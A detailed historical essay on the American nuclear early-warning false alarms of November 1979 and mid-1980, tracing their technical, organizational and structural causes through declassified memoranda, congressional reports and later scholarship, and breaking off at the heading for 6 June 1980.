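# The nuclear early-warning false alarms of 1979 to 1983: were they failures of technology, organization or deterrence?

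## How did missile warning work, and why did minutes matter?

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems repeatedly reported missile attacks that were not happening. The best-known false alarms occurred on 9 November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980, and 26 September 1983. The 1979 and 1980 alarms arose in computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, that assessed missile warnings. The 1983 alarm came from Soviet satellites that watched American missile fields. Officers recognized the reports as false, and neither country fired a missile. People who have studied the episodes still disagree about what kind of failure they were, and therefore about what would have made them less dangerous.

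Both governments relied on deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat is credible only if enough weapons, and someone authorized to order their use, survive a first strike, or if the weapons are launched before it lands. By 1981 Soviet land-based missiles had become so accurate that almost no fixed American installation was likely to survive a direct hit, according to Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981), in *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office. Warning therefore had military value, since it gave aircraft time to take off and a president time to decide how to respond.

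Planners distinguished two kinds of warning. Strategic warning meant signs that an enemy was preparing to attack, such as mobilization. Tactical warning meant an indication that missiles had left their launchers or that bombers were on their way. The false alarms were all errors of tactical warning.

### From the exhaust plume to the command post

After the June 1980 alarms, two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee investigated the American warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described a system of sensors, computers, communication lines, and command posts where officers judged what the data meant.

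Infrared satellites would detect a launch first. Three of them orbited about 21,000 nautical miles up, fixed in position relative to the ground, so each could monitor most of a hemisphere. They detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and the system compared its signature with those recorded from earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Making the system less sensitive would have risked missing a real missile, so designers kept it sensitive and accepted a steady flow of detections that officers had to examine and dismiss.

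Radars came next. A radar bounces radio waves off a solid object, so it could confirm that something was actually flying toward North America, and on what path. It could watch only the approach corridors, though, which is why the satellites gave more warning. The main sensors, in roughly the order in which an attack would have reached them, were these:

| Sensor | What it would detect | Which command posts got its data directly |
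|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Any missile, shortly after launch | All four |
| PAVE PAWS radars in Massachusetts and California | Submarine missiles off the east and west coasts, within minutes of launch | All four |
| Two older radars in Florida | Submarine missiles from the Gulf of Mexico | NORAD only |
| Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radars in Greenland, Alaska and England | Land-based missiles, several minutes after the satellites | NORAD only |
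| PARCS radar in North Dakota | Land-based missiles near the end of their flight | NORAD only |

The order in which sensors detected missiles helped show whether an attack was real. On 21 June 1978 a warning from the PARCS radar system led to a conference call among senior officials. William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, described the incident that day in a short note, *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978). He explained that an attack looked very unlikely from the start because PARCS was one of the last sensors in the sequence, and real missiles should have tripped others earlier. The call lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake.

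This reasoning relied on a design rule called dual phenomenology, which required two kinds of sensor, using different physics, to agree before anyone treated an attack as confirmed. Something that causes a false alarm on an infrared satellite would not normally cause one on a radar at the same moment. Analysts at the aerospace contractor McDonnell Douglas called the chance of matching false alarms from two such systems "infinitesimal". The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute at George Washington University, published that judgment in a collection of declassified records on American launch policy, and its editors note that later analysts were less sure.

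The estimate also assumes that two independent reports stay independent after they leave the sensors, which requires them to travel separately. If they pass through the same computer, one fault there can corrupt both or generate two false ones. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

The obvious place to look for such a fault in the American system was the 427M, the computer system inside Cheyenne Mountain. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in it. One segment processed and displayed the warning data. Another tracked satellites and other objects in orbit. A third, the communications segment, formatted and routed messages between NORAD and the outside world,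 with one computer on live data and another running as a backup. The auditors considered this segment the most critical part of the system because everything had to go through it.

From there the results went to three other command posts. Strategic Air Command (SAC), near Omaha, Nebraska, ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon linked military commanders to the president. An alternate NMCC at Fort Ritchie, Maryland, could take over if the Pentagon center was lost.

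The officers at SAC and the two Pentagon centers had two separate displays for submarine missile attacks, one fed straight from the satellites and PAVE PAWS and one fed by NORAD's analysis of the same data. If NORAD's display showed missiles and the direct one did not, they had good reason to suspect the computers or the line. For land-based missiles they had less to compare. Satellite data reached them directly, but the BMEWS and PARCS radar data, the other half of the cross-check, reached them only after a single computer complex at NORAD had processed it.

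NORAD also had to know that its lines to the other posts were working, so it continuously sent filler messages over the same circuits that would have carried warning of a real attack. The receiving posts used these messages to monitor the connection.

### The conference calls

When the data looked threatening, or just ambiguous, officers at the four posts conferred by telephone. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of call.

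The lowest-level conference was the Missile Display Conference, which took place several times a day on average. Duty officers compared their data, and the call ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America.

If the commander thought a threat was possible, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. It brought in people more senior than the duty officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. They had to work out the nature of the threat and order the first steps to protect American forces. Calling the conference also triggered some routine precautions, such as having the crew of the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepare for takeoff.

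The highest level was the Missile Attack Conference, which would bring in the president. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened one in response to a real warning. But on 6 October 1977 Carter became the first president to take part in a rehearsal, a simulated conference about a surprise Soviet missile attack (National Security Archive, 2024). More than 20 people were on the line. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, remembered a cacophony of voices, and Carter asking how he could take advice from people he did not know. Afterwards the White House ordered the number of participants cut.

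Odom's memorandum of 3 October 1979, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes a real Threat Assessment Conference (Odom, 1979). The NMCC telephoned him at four in the morning. A West Coast radar had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. As NORAD repeated its confidence in the system, Odom wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, the predicted time of impact began to pass, and the duty officer decided not to take the alert any higher. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

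Odom thought that, technically, the officer should have moved up to a NUCFLASH conference, which would have included Brzezinski, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown and General David Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Hart and Goldwater list three levels of conference, none of them called NUCFLASH, and already include the chairman in the Threat Assessment Conference. Practice was probably less orderly than the published scheme. More worryingly, Odom wrote that the White House switchboard could have connected the president at once, but only to uncertain data "on which no confident decision could have been made."

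### Where the minutes went

A land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. A submarine-launched missile needed 15 minutes or less, and possibly much less to reach a coastal target such as Washington.

Warning time is always shorter than flight time, and it depends on the sensor. BMEWS, the main source of missile warning in the early 1960s, gave about 15 minutes against land-based missiles. The satellites of the 1970s raised that to 25 to 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). After the 1977 exercise, the Pentagon gave Carter figures of 17 minutes for an attack by land-based missiles and a little over five for an attack from submarines. These lower figures presumably exclude the time it takes to confirm a detection and get people on the telephone.

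Carrying out an order also took time. In 1975 analysts at RAND, a research organization working for the Air Force, estimated that Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. Other estimates differ considerably. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed around 15 minutes for transmitting and executing the order. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading critic of American launch policy, estimated that the crews' part took at most three minutes.

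Subtracting RAND's seven minutes from the 17 leaves about ten for briefing the president, weighing the evidence and choosing a response. A former colleague later recounted that Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

For a submarine attack, the same subtraction gives a negative number. Soviet submarine missiles of the period were not accurate enough to destroy missile silos, but they could hit Washington, the command posts, the ground-based sensors and the bomber bases, and so destroy the means of giving an order before anyone had given one. In mid-1981 the Defense Department examined a case in which missiles struck the command system only 3.5 minutes after the first one left the water. It found no combination of equipment and procedures that could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send out the order in that time.

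The weapons depended on warning to different degrees. Ballistic missile submarines at sea could wait, since an enemy was unlikely to find them. Planners had long considered land-based missiles safe in their hardened silos, but now doubted it. Bombers had always needed warning, because any caught on the runway would be destroyed.

### Why bomber crews started their engines

When American warning systems indicated an attack, SAC's duty controller could send crews to the bombers and refueling tankers and have them start their engines before anyone knew whether the warning was real. If a submarine missile was minutes away, crews who waited for confirmation might not get off the ground. Starting the engines was less alarming than it sounds, because crews shut them down again if the warning was false.

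Starting the engines was several steps short of an attack. The aircraft still had to take off, which they could do just to avoid being destroyed on the ground, and they could be recalled once airborne. To go on to their targets, crews needed a specially coded message carrying the president's order, since only the president could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Hart and Goldwater considered the engine starts prudent for this reason, and thought SAC's commander needed the authority to order them.

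A missile has no such intermediate stage, because nobody can recall it after launch. For this reason, the National Security Council's planning board already doubted around 1960 that the United States would ever fire missiles solely on information from a warning system.

### Launching on warning, riding out, and an ambiguous phrase

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. Its appeal is that the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos. The alternative, ride-out, means absorbing the attack and retaliating with whatever survives. The distinction matters for every false alarm, though how far either country relied on launching early is disputed.

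A country that rides out an attack before retaliating can tell that a warning was false when the predicted time of impact passes and nothing explodes. Odom's duty officer had early evidence of this kind in October 1979. Launch on warning requires leaders to decide before the predicted impact.

People use "launch under attack" in two senses. In American documents it usually means much the same as launch on warning. The Joint Chiefs defined it as carrying out the nuclear war plan after tactical warning and before the first impact. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress of where to put a new missile, also used the phrase this way and stressed that such a launch would require "an unprecedentedly weighty decision" within a few minutes, based on data from remote sensors. According to Blair, however, SAC applied the term to a somewhat delayed launch,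 after some confirmation of the attack had come in.

In accounts of Soviet practice, notably those of the analyst Pavel Podvig, launch under attack means firing while an attack is in progress but after the first warheads have exploded. A false alarm could in principle set off a launch under attack in the American sense, but it would not meet Podvig's condition because no warheads would have exploded.

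### Three explanations of the danger

There are three kinds of explanation for the false alarms. A single alarm can have causes of all three kinds, but each kind of explanation suggests a different remedy.

A technical explanation attributes the danger to a faulty component or a poor design. It would be supported if engineers could isolate, reproduce and remove a specific fault, and alarms of that type then stopped. The General Accounting Office reasoned in a similar way when it expected a separate test facility and better checks on outgoing messages to prevent the failures of 1979 and 1980 from recurring, although it blamed faulty procedures as well as software.

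An organizational explanation attributes the false alarms to the people and procedures running the system. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has made the best-known case of this sort. The explanation is stronger if managers had known about a hazard and left it alone, if different faults kept appearing under the same arrangements, or if investigators blamed a broken part or a careless operator and looked no further. Evidence that trained staff reliably caught errors would count against it.

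A structural explanation attributes the failures to the incentives that rivalry and deterrence create, above all the pressure to act before warheads land. Blair's work is in this category. Support for this explanation would come from evidence that the same technical error becomes more or less dangerous depending on how tense relations are, how many forces are on alert, and whether leaders plan to decide before or after the first impact.

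## What happened at NORAD on 9 November 1979?

The alarm of 9 November 1979 began when NORAD was testing its 427M computers with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and simulated data got into the display that officers watched for real missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), prepared for President Carter, is the fullest early account. Nearly all of it is a memorandum by Brown, the secretary of defense. Odom and Brzezinski added short covering notes.

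### From mass attack to false alarm

Duty officers at Cheyenne Mountain saw a mass missile raid appear on their screens, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles headed for North America. They could not immediately tell that it was a simulation. NORAD's computers automatically passed warnings to other command posts, so the simulated attack also appeared at SAC, at the NMCC in the Pentagon and at the alternate center at Fort Ritchie.

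The false attack looked convincing. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes an attack aimed at command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, which was just what the officers had practiced for. He adds that it did not look like a local glitch, because all four command posts showed it. But the agreement between the posts was very little evidence that the attack was real, because their displays were all repeating the output of the same computers in Colorado.

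NORAD's staff started the alerting and verification procedures for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the NMCC's deputy director for operations convened a Threat Assessment Conference, the second of three levels of warning call.

According to Brown, officers at SAC and the NMCC noticed anomalies in less than a minute, and officers at NORAD in about a minute. The simulated data put missiles on NORAD's display but did not affect the satellites or radars. The infrared satellites and their communication links were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine missiles. SAC and the Pentagon could check the satellite data without relying on NORAD, because the satellites sent it directly to all four posts.

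This check depended on working sensors, because an empty satellite display is reassuring only if the officers know that the satellite is functioning. Brown assured Carter that it was. Wright argues that the situation would have been much more serious if communications had been down, or if the radars had happened to detect an unrelated missile launch. Such a coincidence was unlikely on any given morning, but plausible. Four months later the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the early track of one seemed to point toward the United States. That launch led to its own Threat Assessment Conference.

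The sources disagree about how long the November alarm lasted. Brown wrote that the conference had conclusively judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, a short anniversary note, reports that test data flowed into the live system for three minutes, and that eight minutes passed between the data's first appearance and NORAD's assessment that no strategic attack was under way. The accounts may differ because Brown's figure ends when the conference reached its judgment, and the note's ends when NORAD formally stated its confidence.

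The sources conflict more seriously over what NORAD decided. The headline of a 2020 National Security Archive posting also gives eight minutes, but has NORAD reaching the opposite conclusion, that an "Attack Was Underway". The headline is almost certainly wrong. It contradicts both Brown's memorandum and NORAD's own officers, who told Senator Gary Hart in December 1979 that almost from the outset they had thought the warning was very probably false. If NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way, the next step would have been a Missile Attack Conference with the president on the line. Brown wrote that one was unnecessary, and Hart and Goldwater found that none had ever taken place. Most likely, someone left out the word "no", since the Air Force Historical Foundation's wording is "no strategic attack was underway".

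According to the same headline, the screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles. This is easier to reconcile with Brown's figure of more than 200, because he counted only missiles from submarines, and a simulated mass attack would presumably have included many more from land.

### What took off, and what stayed on the ground

By the time the conference ended, aircraft had taken off or were about to. NORAD alerted its interceptor force and launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, wrote a week later of "a dozen planes". The interceptors' job was to meet any bombers that might have followed the missiles, since fighters could not stop the missiles themselves.

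The National Emergency Airborne Command Post also took off. The president was supposed to direct American forces from this converted Boeing 747 during a nuclear war. It left Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, without the president or the secretary of defense, the two people with the authority to give the orders. In a real attack, an early takeoff would have saved the aircraft and its staff but left both officials on the ground.

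Brown told Carter that the Pentagon was reviewing the procedures for launching air defense and command aircraft, and he grouped both launches with the false alarm itself as matters that needed correction. In a 28 November cable to the NATO allies, the State Department attributed the fighters' launch to an earlier alert, but Scott Sagan later established that there had been no such alert.

Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces reacted. Brown stated categorically that nobody activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher state of alert for any American nuclear force. Several later accounts describe a strong reaction. Wright writes that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that the missile crews were on the highest alert and the bomber crews were on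 board. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, an essay for the Arms Control Association, writes that both forces were on "full alert".

Brown had an obvious interest in reassuring the president, but he reported the awkward launches of the fighters and the command aircraft in a top-secret memorandum written within two weeks of the event. He was also open about bomber alerts when they occurred. After the false alarm of 3 June 1980, he told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that SAC had sent its crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. Later writers probably misdated this reaction to November 1979, an easy mistake because summaries often treat the alarms of 1979 and 1980 together.

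Brown's June memorandum raises a doubt about his version, because he explained there that SAC started engines as a precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous. If SAC already did this in November, it is odd that it did not order crews to do so when a display showed a mass attack. Perhaps its officers spotted the anomalies before giving the order. Brown's wording is also consistent with missile crews hearing about the warning but receiving no instructions. On balance, his account is the better one, at least for the bombers.

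### The "wrong tape"

The popular explanation for the alarm is that somebody at NORAD put a training tape into the wrong computer. Newspapers printed it within days, based on Pentagon briefings, and it has lasted. Wright writes that a technician inserted the tape by mistake. UPI (2019) reported in a fortieth-anniversary article that NORAD's systems misread a missile launch drill as a real attack.

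The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. The simulated attack came from software that NORAD was using to test the 427M, and it passed into the regular warning display for reasons that nobody could explain. There may still have been a tape, because the State Department told NATO in a cable that part of a test tape had been transmitted by mistake. But it specifically denied that an operator had made an error, and the evidence does not support the story that a careless technician picked up the wrong tape.

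NORAD investigated the false alarm through an Operations Review Board, which worked much like an aircraft accident board. The board spent about four months on testing and analysis, focusing on a piece of equipment called the Message Generator Recorder, and ran its last test on 14 February 1980. NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, told the Air Force chief of staff in a letter that the tests could not replicate "the precise mode of failure" of the recorder (Hartinger 1980). He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

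The investigators had a less complete explanation than the newspapers did. This weakens a technical explanation of the danger, because engineers who cannot reproduce a fault cannot show that they have removed it. They can only prevent it from causing harm in the same way again.

The evidence is much better on how the test data reached the live display. NORAD was using one system for both testing and warning. The Air Force had planned for the 427M to reach its initial operational capability in 1976. NORAD brought it on line in 1979, but in May 1981 the General Accounting Office still expected it to reach that milestone only in November. NORAD was therefore relying on the computers for warning while people were still developing and testing them. Brown gave a slightly different account, of a test computer connected to the main system. In either version, nothing physically prevented test data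 from reaching the live display.

When Hart asked in December 1979 why anyone had allowed development testing on the 427M, the briefers replied that NORAD had recognized the problem before the false alarm and recommended an auxiliary computer for running tests in isolation. Its request had been refused for "lack of funds".

This is the strongest evidence that the November alarm had an organizational cause. The people responsible for the system had identified the hazard and proposed roughly the right remedy, and the organization that controlled the money had not paid for it. The briefers were defending their own command and had good reason to mention another organization's refusal. But the Pentagon funded a separate facility soon after the alarm, which suggests that it had not made one a priority before.

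### Did Brzezinski get a call at three in the morning?

The best-known story about 9 November comes from Robert Gates, who worked on the National Security Council staff under Carter. In his 1996 memoir, *From the Shadows*, Gates retold what he had heard from Brzezinski.

In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles at the United States. Brzezinski said he would wait for a second call confirming the launch and the targets before he called Carter. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called again and reported 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he expected everyone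 to be dead within half an hour. According to Gates, someone had put military exercise tapes into the computer system.

The National Security Archive used this passage in 2012 to introduce its collection of documents on the false alarms, and dated the call to 9 November 1979. Records that have come out since make the date doubtful. Most of the details fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 better:

| Gates's story | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
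|---|---|---|
| The first call came at 3 a.m. | The first press report put the alert in the "morning", with no hour | The alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington |
| 250 missiles, then 2,200 | More than 200 from submarines; 1,400 in all | SAC's display showed 2, then 200, then 2,020 |
| Three calls before it was over | Six to eight minutes in all | 32 minutes until the conference ended |
| Brzezinski asked whether SAC was launching its planes | No nuclear-armed aircraft activated, according to Brown | SAC crews started their engines |
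| Exercise tapes were to blame | A simulated attack from a test | A fault in a NORAD computer |

The timing is the most persuasive of these. Three telephone conversations, with time between them for Odom to find out more, would fit easily into half an hour but would be hard to fit into an alarm that officers at SAC doubted within a minute and dismissed within six or eight. The numbers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Nothing in the November records is close to 2,200, whereas the June displays jumped from 200 to 2,020, and a person could well misremember those figures years later as 250 and 2,200. The tape is the only detail that belongs to November.

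According to his own notes, Odom was also on the telephone in June. On the afternoon of 6 June 1980 he reported another false alarm in a short memorandum, the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). He compared the alarm with the information that had triggered a threat assessment conference call "in the early morning of June 3". The headlines of the Archive's 2020 posting include another remark of his about the June call: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

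None of these notes records Brzezinski taking part in a call. When the NMCC telephoned Odom about the supposed missile off Oregon in October 1979, it did not bring Brzezinski into the call, and Odom described it to him afterwards in writing. That may have been the normal pattern. If Odom was writing to Brzezinski, his remark about monitoring the June call would be a strange thing to tell a man he had woken three times that night. However, the notes are brief, and Odom might not have bothered to record a conversation that both men remembered.

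Gates, or Brzezinski in telling him the story, most likely combined the nighttime setting and rising missile count of June 1980 with the exercise tape of November 1979. The only evidence for how close Brzezinski came to calling Carter is still his own recollection, which Gates published second-hand sixteen years later.

Corrections have not fully separated the two incidents. Kimball revised his essay in March 2020 to reflect the newly declassified documents, and moved the telephone call to 3 June 1980. But he kept simulation software as the cause of the alarm. He also wrote that Brzezinski was about to recommend immediate nuclear retaliation. Gates had written only that Brzezinski was convinced of the need to hit back and was about to call the president.

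Moving the call to June also explains an early account of the November alarm. In *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack*, a newspaper report listed by the nuclear security nonprofit NTI (1979), officials said the alert was not urgent enough to justify notifying top government or military leaders. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, raised this point when he protested to Carter, and Hart wanted to know why nobody had informed the president or the secretary of defense. In 2012 the Archive supposed that officials had hidden the call to Brzezinski from reporters to avoid frightening the public further. But if there was no call that day, officials had none to hide, and the alarm would have gone no higher than the Threat Assessment Conference, as Brown's account also implies.

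### The repair

Brown told Carter in November that the Pentagon had already eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Under a new rule, nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it in advance and warning everyone concerned. Brown thought the episode had, on the whole, vindicated the warning system.

Test data entered the system as real data twice more within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a file of memoranda from 7 March, describes both cases. On 5 March technicians were testing the new PAVE PAWS radar on the West Coast, which was not yet in service. The first two simulations ran without trouble, but in the third the radar's computer wrongly identified one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. A minute later NORAD convened a Missile Display Conference, the lowest level of warning call.

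The next day NORAD, SAC and the NMCC were testing the 427M with data from a warning satellite. An operator at the satellite's ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and the test data went out as real. The Joint Staff's draft blamed that operator, but William Perry, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, wrote that an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, had given the Australian station the wrong instruction.

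No forces reacted on either day. For the second test, the organizers had notified all the participants 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights in NORAD's command center and kept a telephone line open between the posts, so everybody knew at once what had happened. The new precautions had not kept test data out of the live system, as Brown had promised they would. They protected against the consequences only because the people watching already knew that a test was in progress. Perry was uneasy enough to send an assistant secretary, Gerald Dinneen, to NORAD immediately to look for further corrections. A week later Hartinger assured the Air Force chief of staff that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition of the November alarm, but noted that a test facility away from Cheyenne Mountain was still to come.

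This facility, the permanent repair, cost $16 million and stood in Colorado Springs, physically and electrically separate from the mountain. The General Accounting Office described it as a functional equivalent of the 427M, built mostly around computers leased from Honeywell. Programmers could develop software there and test it under heavy load without touching the computers used for missile warning. Approvals that would normally have taken 12 to 18 months took less than two months, and Hart and Goldwater cited this as a model for buying military computers.

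The review board had been unable to determine what had gone wrong in the Message Generator Recorder, but the facility would keep simulated attacks on a different set of computers whatever the cause. The facility began limited operation on 29 September 1980, more than ten months after the alarm. By then NORAD's computers had sent out three more false warnings, and Brown had told Carter that these could not be traced to improper test procedures.

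## How did one faulty chip produce three alarms in 1980?

The false warnings of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980 originated in a communications multiplexer, a device that handled messages leaving Cheyenne Mountain. The sensors had detected no attack, and NORAD's main computer had analyzed the data and correctly reported none.

The multiplexer converted results from the main computer into a form that a communications line could carry. It contained a minicomputer, and a circuit board connected the minicomputer's output to the lines. The lines ran to SAC, the NMCC, the alternate NMCC and a Canadian headquarters in Ottawa.

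Hart and Goldwater found that the filler messages NORAD constantly sent to check these lines had the same format as a real attack warning. Each had spaces for the numbers of submarine-launched and land-based missiles. NORAD normally filled these with zeros, so it was continuously reporting an attack by zero missiles. When a chip began to fail, some of the zeros turned into 2s. Which numbers changed, and which post received them, was random. The posts' displays showed the altered numbers automatically, as they would have for a real warning.

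Chips fail sooner or later, so the design of the message was arguably the more serious fault. If the line check had used its own format, a stray 2 would have produced only a garbled line check. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) blamed a hardware failure "coupled with bad design" and said the system used none of the standard methods for detecting errors in these messages.

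NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and stayed clear throughout, so officers there could tell the other posts that they saw no attack. But because NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, they could not see what SAC was looking at, or that their own equipment had produced it.

### How a 0 could become a 2

The following example is illustrative and does not reproduce NORAD's actual message code. Computers store each digit as a pattern of bits, which are either 0 or 1. In ASCII, a common character code, the digit 0 is 0110000 and the digit 2 is 0110010. They differ only in the second bit from the right, and the same is true in other common codes. The suspect chip was a 74175, a standard part that holds four bits at a time. If one of its four outputs sometimes gave a 1 instead of a 0, it could turn the digit 0 into a 2.

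A sender can guard against this by calculating a check value from the message and sending it along. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the answers differ. A very simple check value is the sum of the digits. Suppose that the main computer reports 0000 missiles and the faulty circuit changes this to 2020:

| | Check calculated before the faulty circuit | Check calculated after the faulty circuit |
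|---|---|---|
| Count from the main computer | 0000 | 0000 |
| Count after the faulty circuit | 2020 | 2020 |
| Check value sent with the message | 0 | 4 |
| Sum that SAC calculates on arrival | 4 | 4 |
| Result | The values disagree, so SAC rejects the message | The values agree, so SAC displays 2,020 missiles |

In the second case, the check shows only that the line transmitted the wrong number accurately. Where the check is made therefore matters as much as its strength.

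The strength of the error check also matters. A parity bit, one of the oldest checks, records whether a block of data contains an odd or even number of 1s. It would catch a change from 0000 to 2000. But a single parity bit covering the whole count would miss 2020, because changing two bits doesn't affect whether the total is odd or even. A cyclic redundancy check treats the whole message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using a special kind of arithmetic, and sends the remainder. It catches nearly all errors of this sort.

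The story of zeros turning into 2s fits most of what the displays showed, but not all of it:

| | SAC | NMCC | Alternate NMCC | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | None | 9,000 | None |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, then 2,020 | 200, then 220 | None | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | None |

Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, a minute-by-minute reconstruction, pointed out that the 9,000 and the 6 are exceptions. In ASCII, a 0 becomes a 6 or a 9 only if two bits change, and the change to a 9 does not involve the bit that makes a 2, so one bad output could not have produced all these readings. A chip failing in several of its four positions perhaps could have. Borning wrote of random digits, whereas the official accounts mention only 2s. Nobody seems to have explained the 9,000 or the 6.

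### 28 May: six seconds

The first alarm entered the public record in 2012, when the National Security Archive published a declassified memorandum mentioning it. For six seconds on 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. The alternate NMCC's display showed 9,000 for about as long. Brown wrote in a Department of Defense memorandum, sent to Carter on 7 June, that the two readings appeared at nearly the same time. Budura (1980), a NORAD staff officer, wrote in the talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* that they appeared at different times.

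Nobody convened a conference or alerted any forces, and NORAD began a technical investigation. Podvig supposes that officers attributed the readings to a random equipment failure. NORAD could only estimate that such failures happened two or three times a year, since it had kept no records of them before June.

### 3 June: 33 minutes

The times below follow Podvig, who combined the hour in the Senate report with the minutes in the NORAD talking paper. At 2:25 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC telephoned NORAD, which reported no sign of a launch, although the official timelines do not mention this call.

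At 2:27 SAC's duty controller sounded the alarm, and bomber and tanker crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Borning counts about 100 B-52 crews among them. NORAD reported all clear a minute later. SAC's display went blank, and its commander ordered the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board.

The false data returned at 2:31, when SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, again attributed to BMEWS. SAC had no direct feed from those radars, but it had one from the satellites. The satellites would have detected 2,020 launches well before the radars did, and they had detected none.

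At 2:37 a false warning also appeared at the Pentagon, where the NMCC's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. Two minutes later the duty officer convened a Missile Display Conference, the lowest level of warning call. The display then changed to 220 land-based missiles and indicated that all had already landed.

Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and each post's screens showed something different. In November 1979, the screens at all four posts had shown the same plausible attack. The 1980 fault was easier to recognize because the failing chip corrupted the messages at random. A fault that sent the same believable count to every post would have been harder to dismiss, though the direct sensor data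 would still have contradicted it.

Budura recorded that NORAD assessed the information as false at 2:40. Nevertheless, at 2:49 the NMCC's duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference, the level that brings in senior commanders. Hart and Goldwater explained this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous", since the participants could have ended the incident much earlier, and he suspects that they followed checklists over their own judgment. Brown wrote to Carter that the NMCC requested a NORAD assessment when it upgraded the call, so another possible motive is that the Pentagon may have wanted a formal answer from NORAD's commander in addition to what NORAD's staff had already told it.

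The higher level of conference triggered further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post, an aircraft from which officers could pass orders to American forces if their headquarters were destroyed, took off from Hawaii. Budura put the launch at 2:51, three minutes before NORAD formally stated that there was no attack. Hart and Goldwater put it after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Both could be right if 2:51 was the time of the order and the aircraft took off a few minutes later. On either account, the aircraft left at least ten minutes after NORAD had first called the data false, and it stayed up for several hours.

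The president's airborne command post, at Andrews, taxied into position for takeoff. According to a Pentagon fact sheet published by the National Security Archive, the threat had disappeared from the NMCC's screens by then, so the senior watch officer there told the crew to hold. Podvig places this in the first four minutes of the alarm. However, Brown wrote that only SAC's display showed missiles at that stage and that the NMCC's showed none until 2:37, so the aircraft may have taxied later than Podvig thinks.

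The Threat Assessment Conference ended at 2:57, and SAC ended its alert a minute later. Borning describes a much shorter alarm, canceled after three minutes and 12 seconds. He is probably counting only to NORAD's first all clear, at 2:28. He also puts the engine starts after the Pentagon's display lit up, but the official accounts put them ten minutes before. He adds that land-based missile crews went to a higher state of alert and that submarines received notice of the warning. The *New York Times* reported this at the time, but the Pentagon's fact sheet and Brown's memorandum mention neither.

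Reviewing the 33 minutes, Senators Hart and Goldwater thought that the controllers had been good at recognizing bad data, but noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards. They wondered whether the same people, while still looking for the source of the error, could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data.

### 6 June: the trap that did not work

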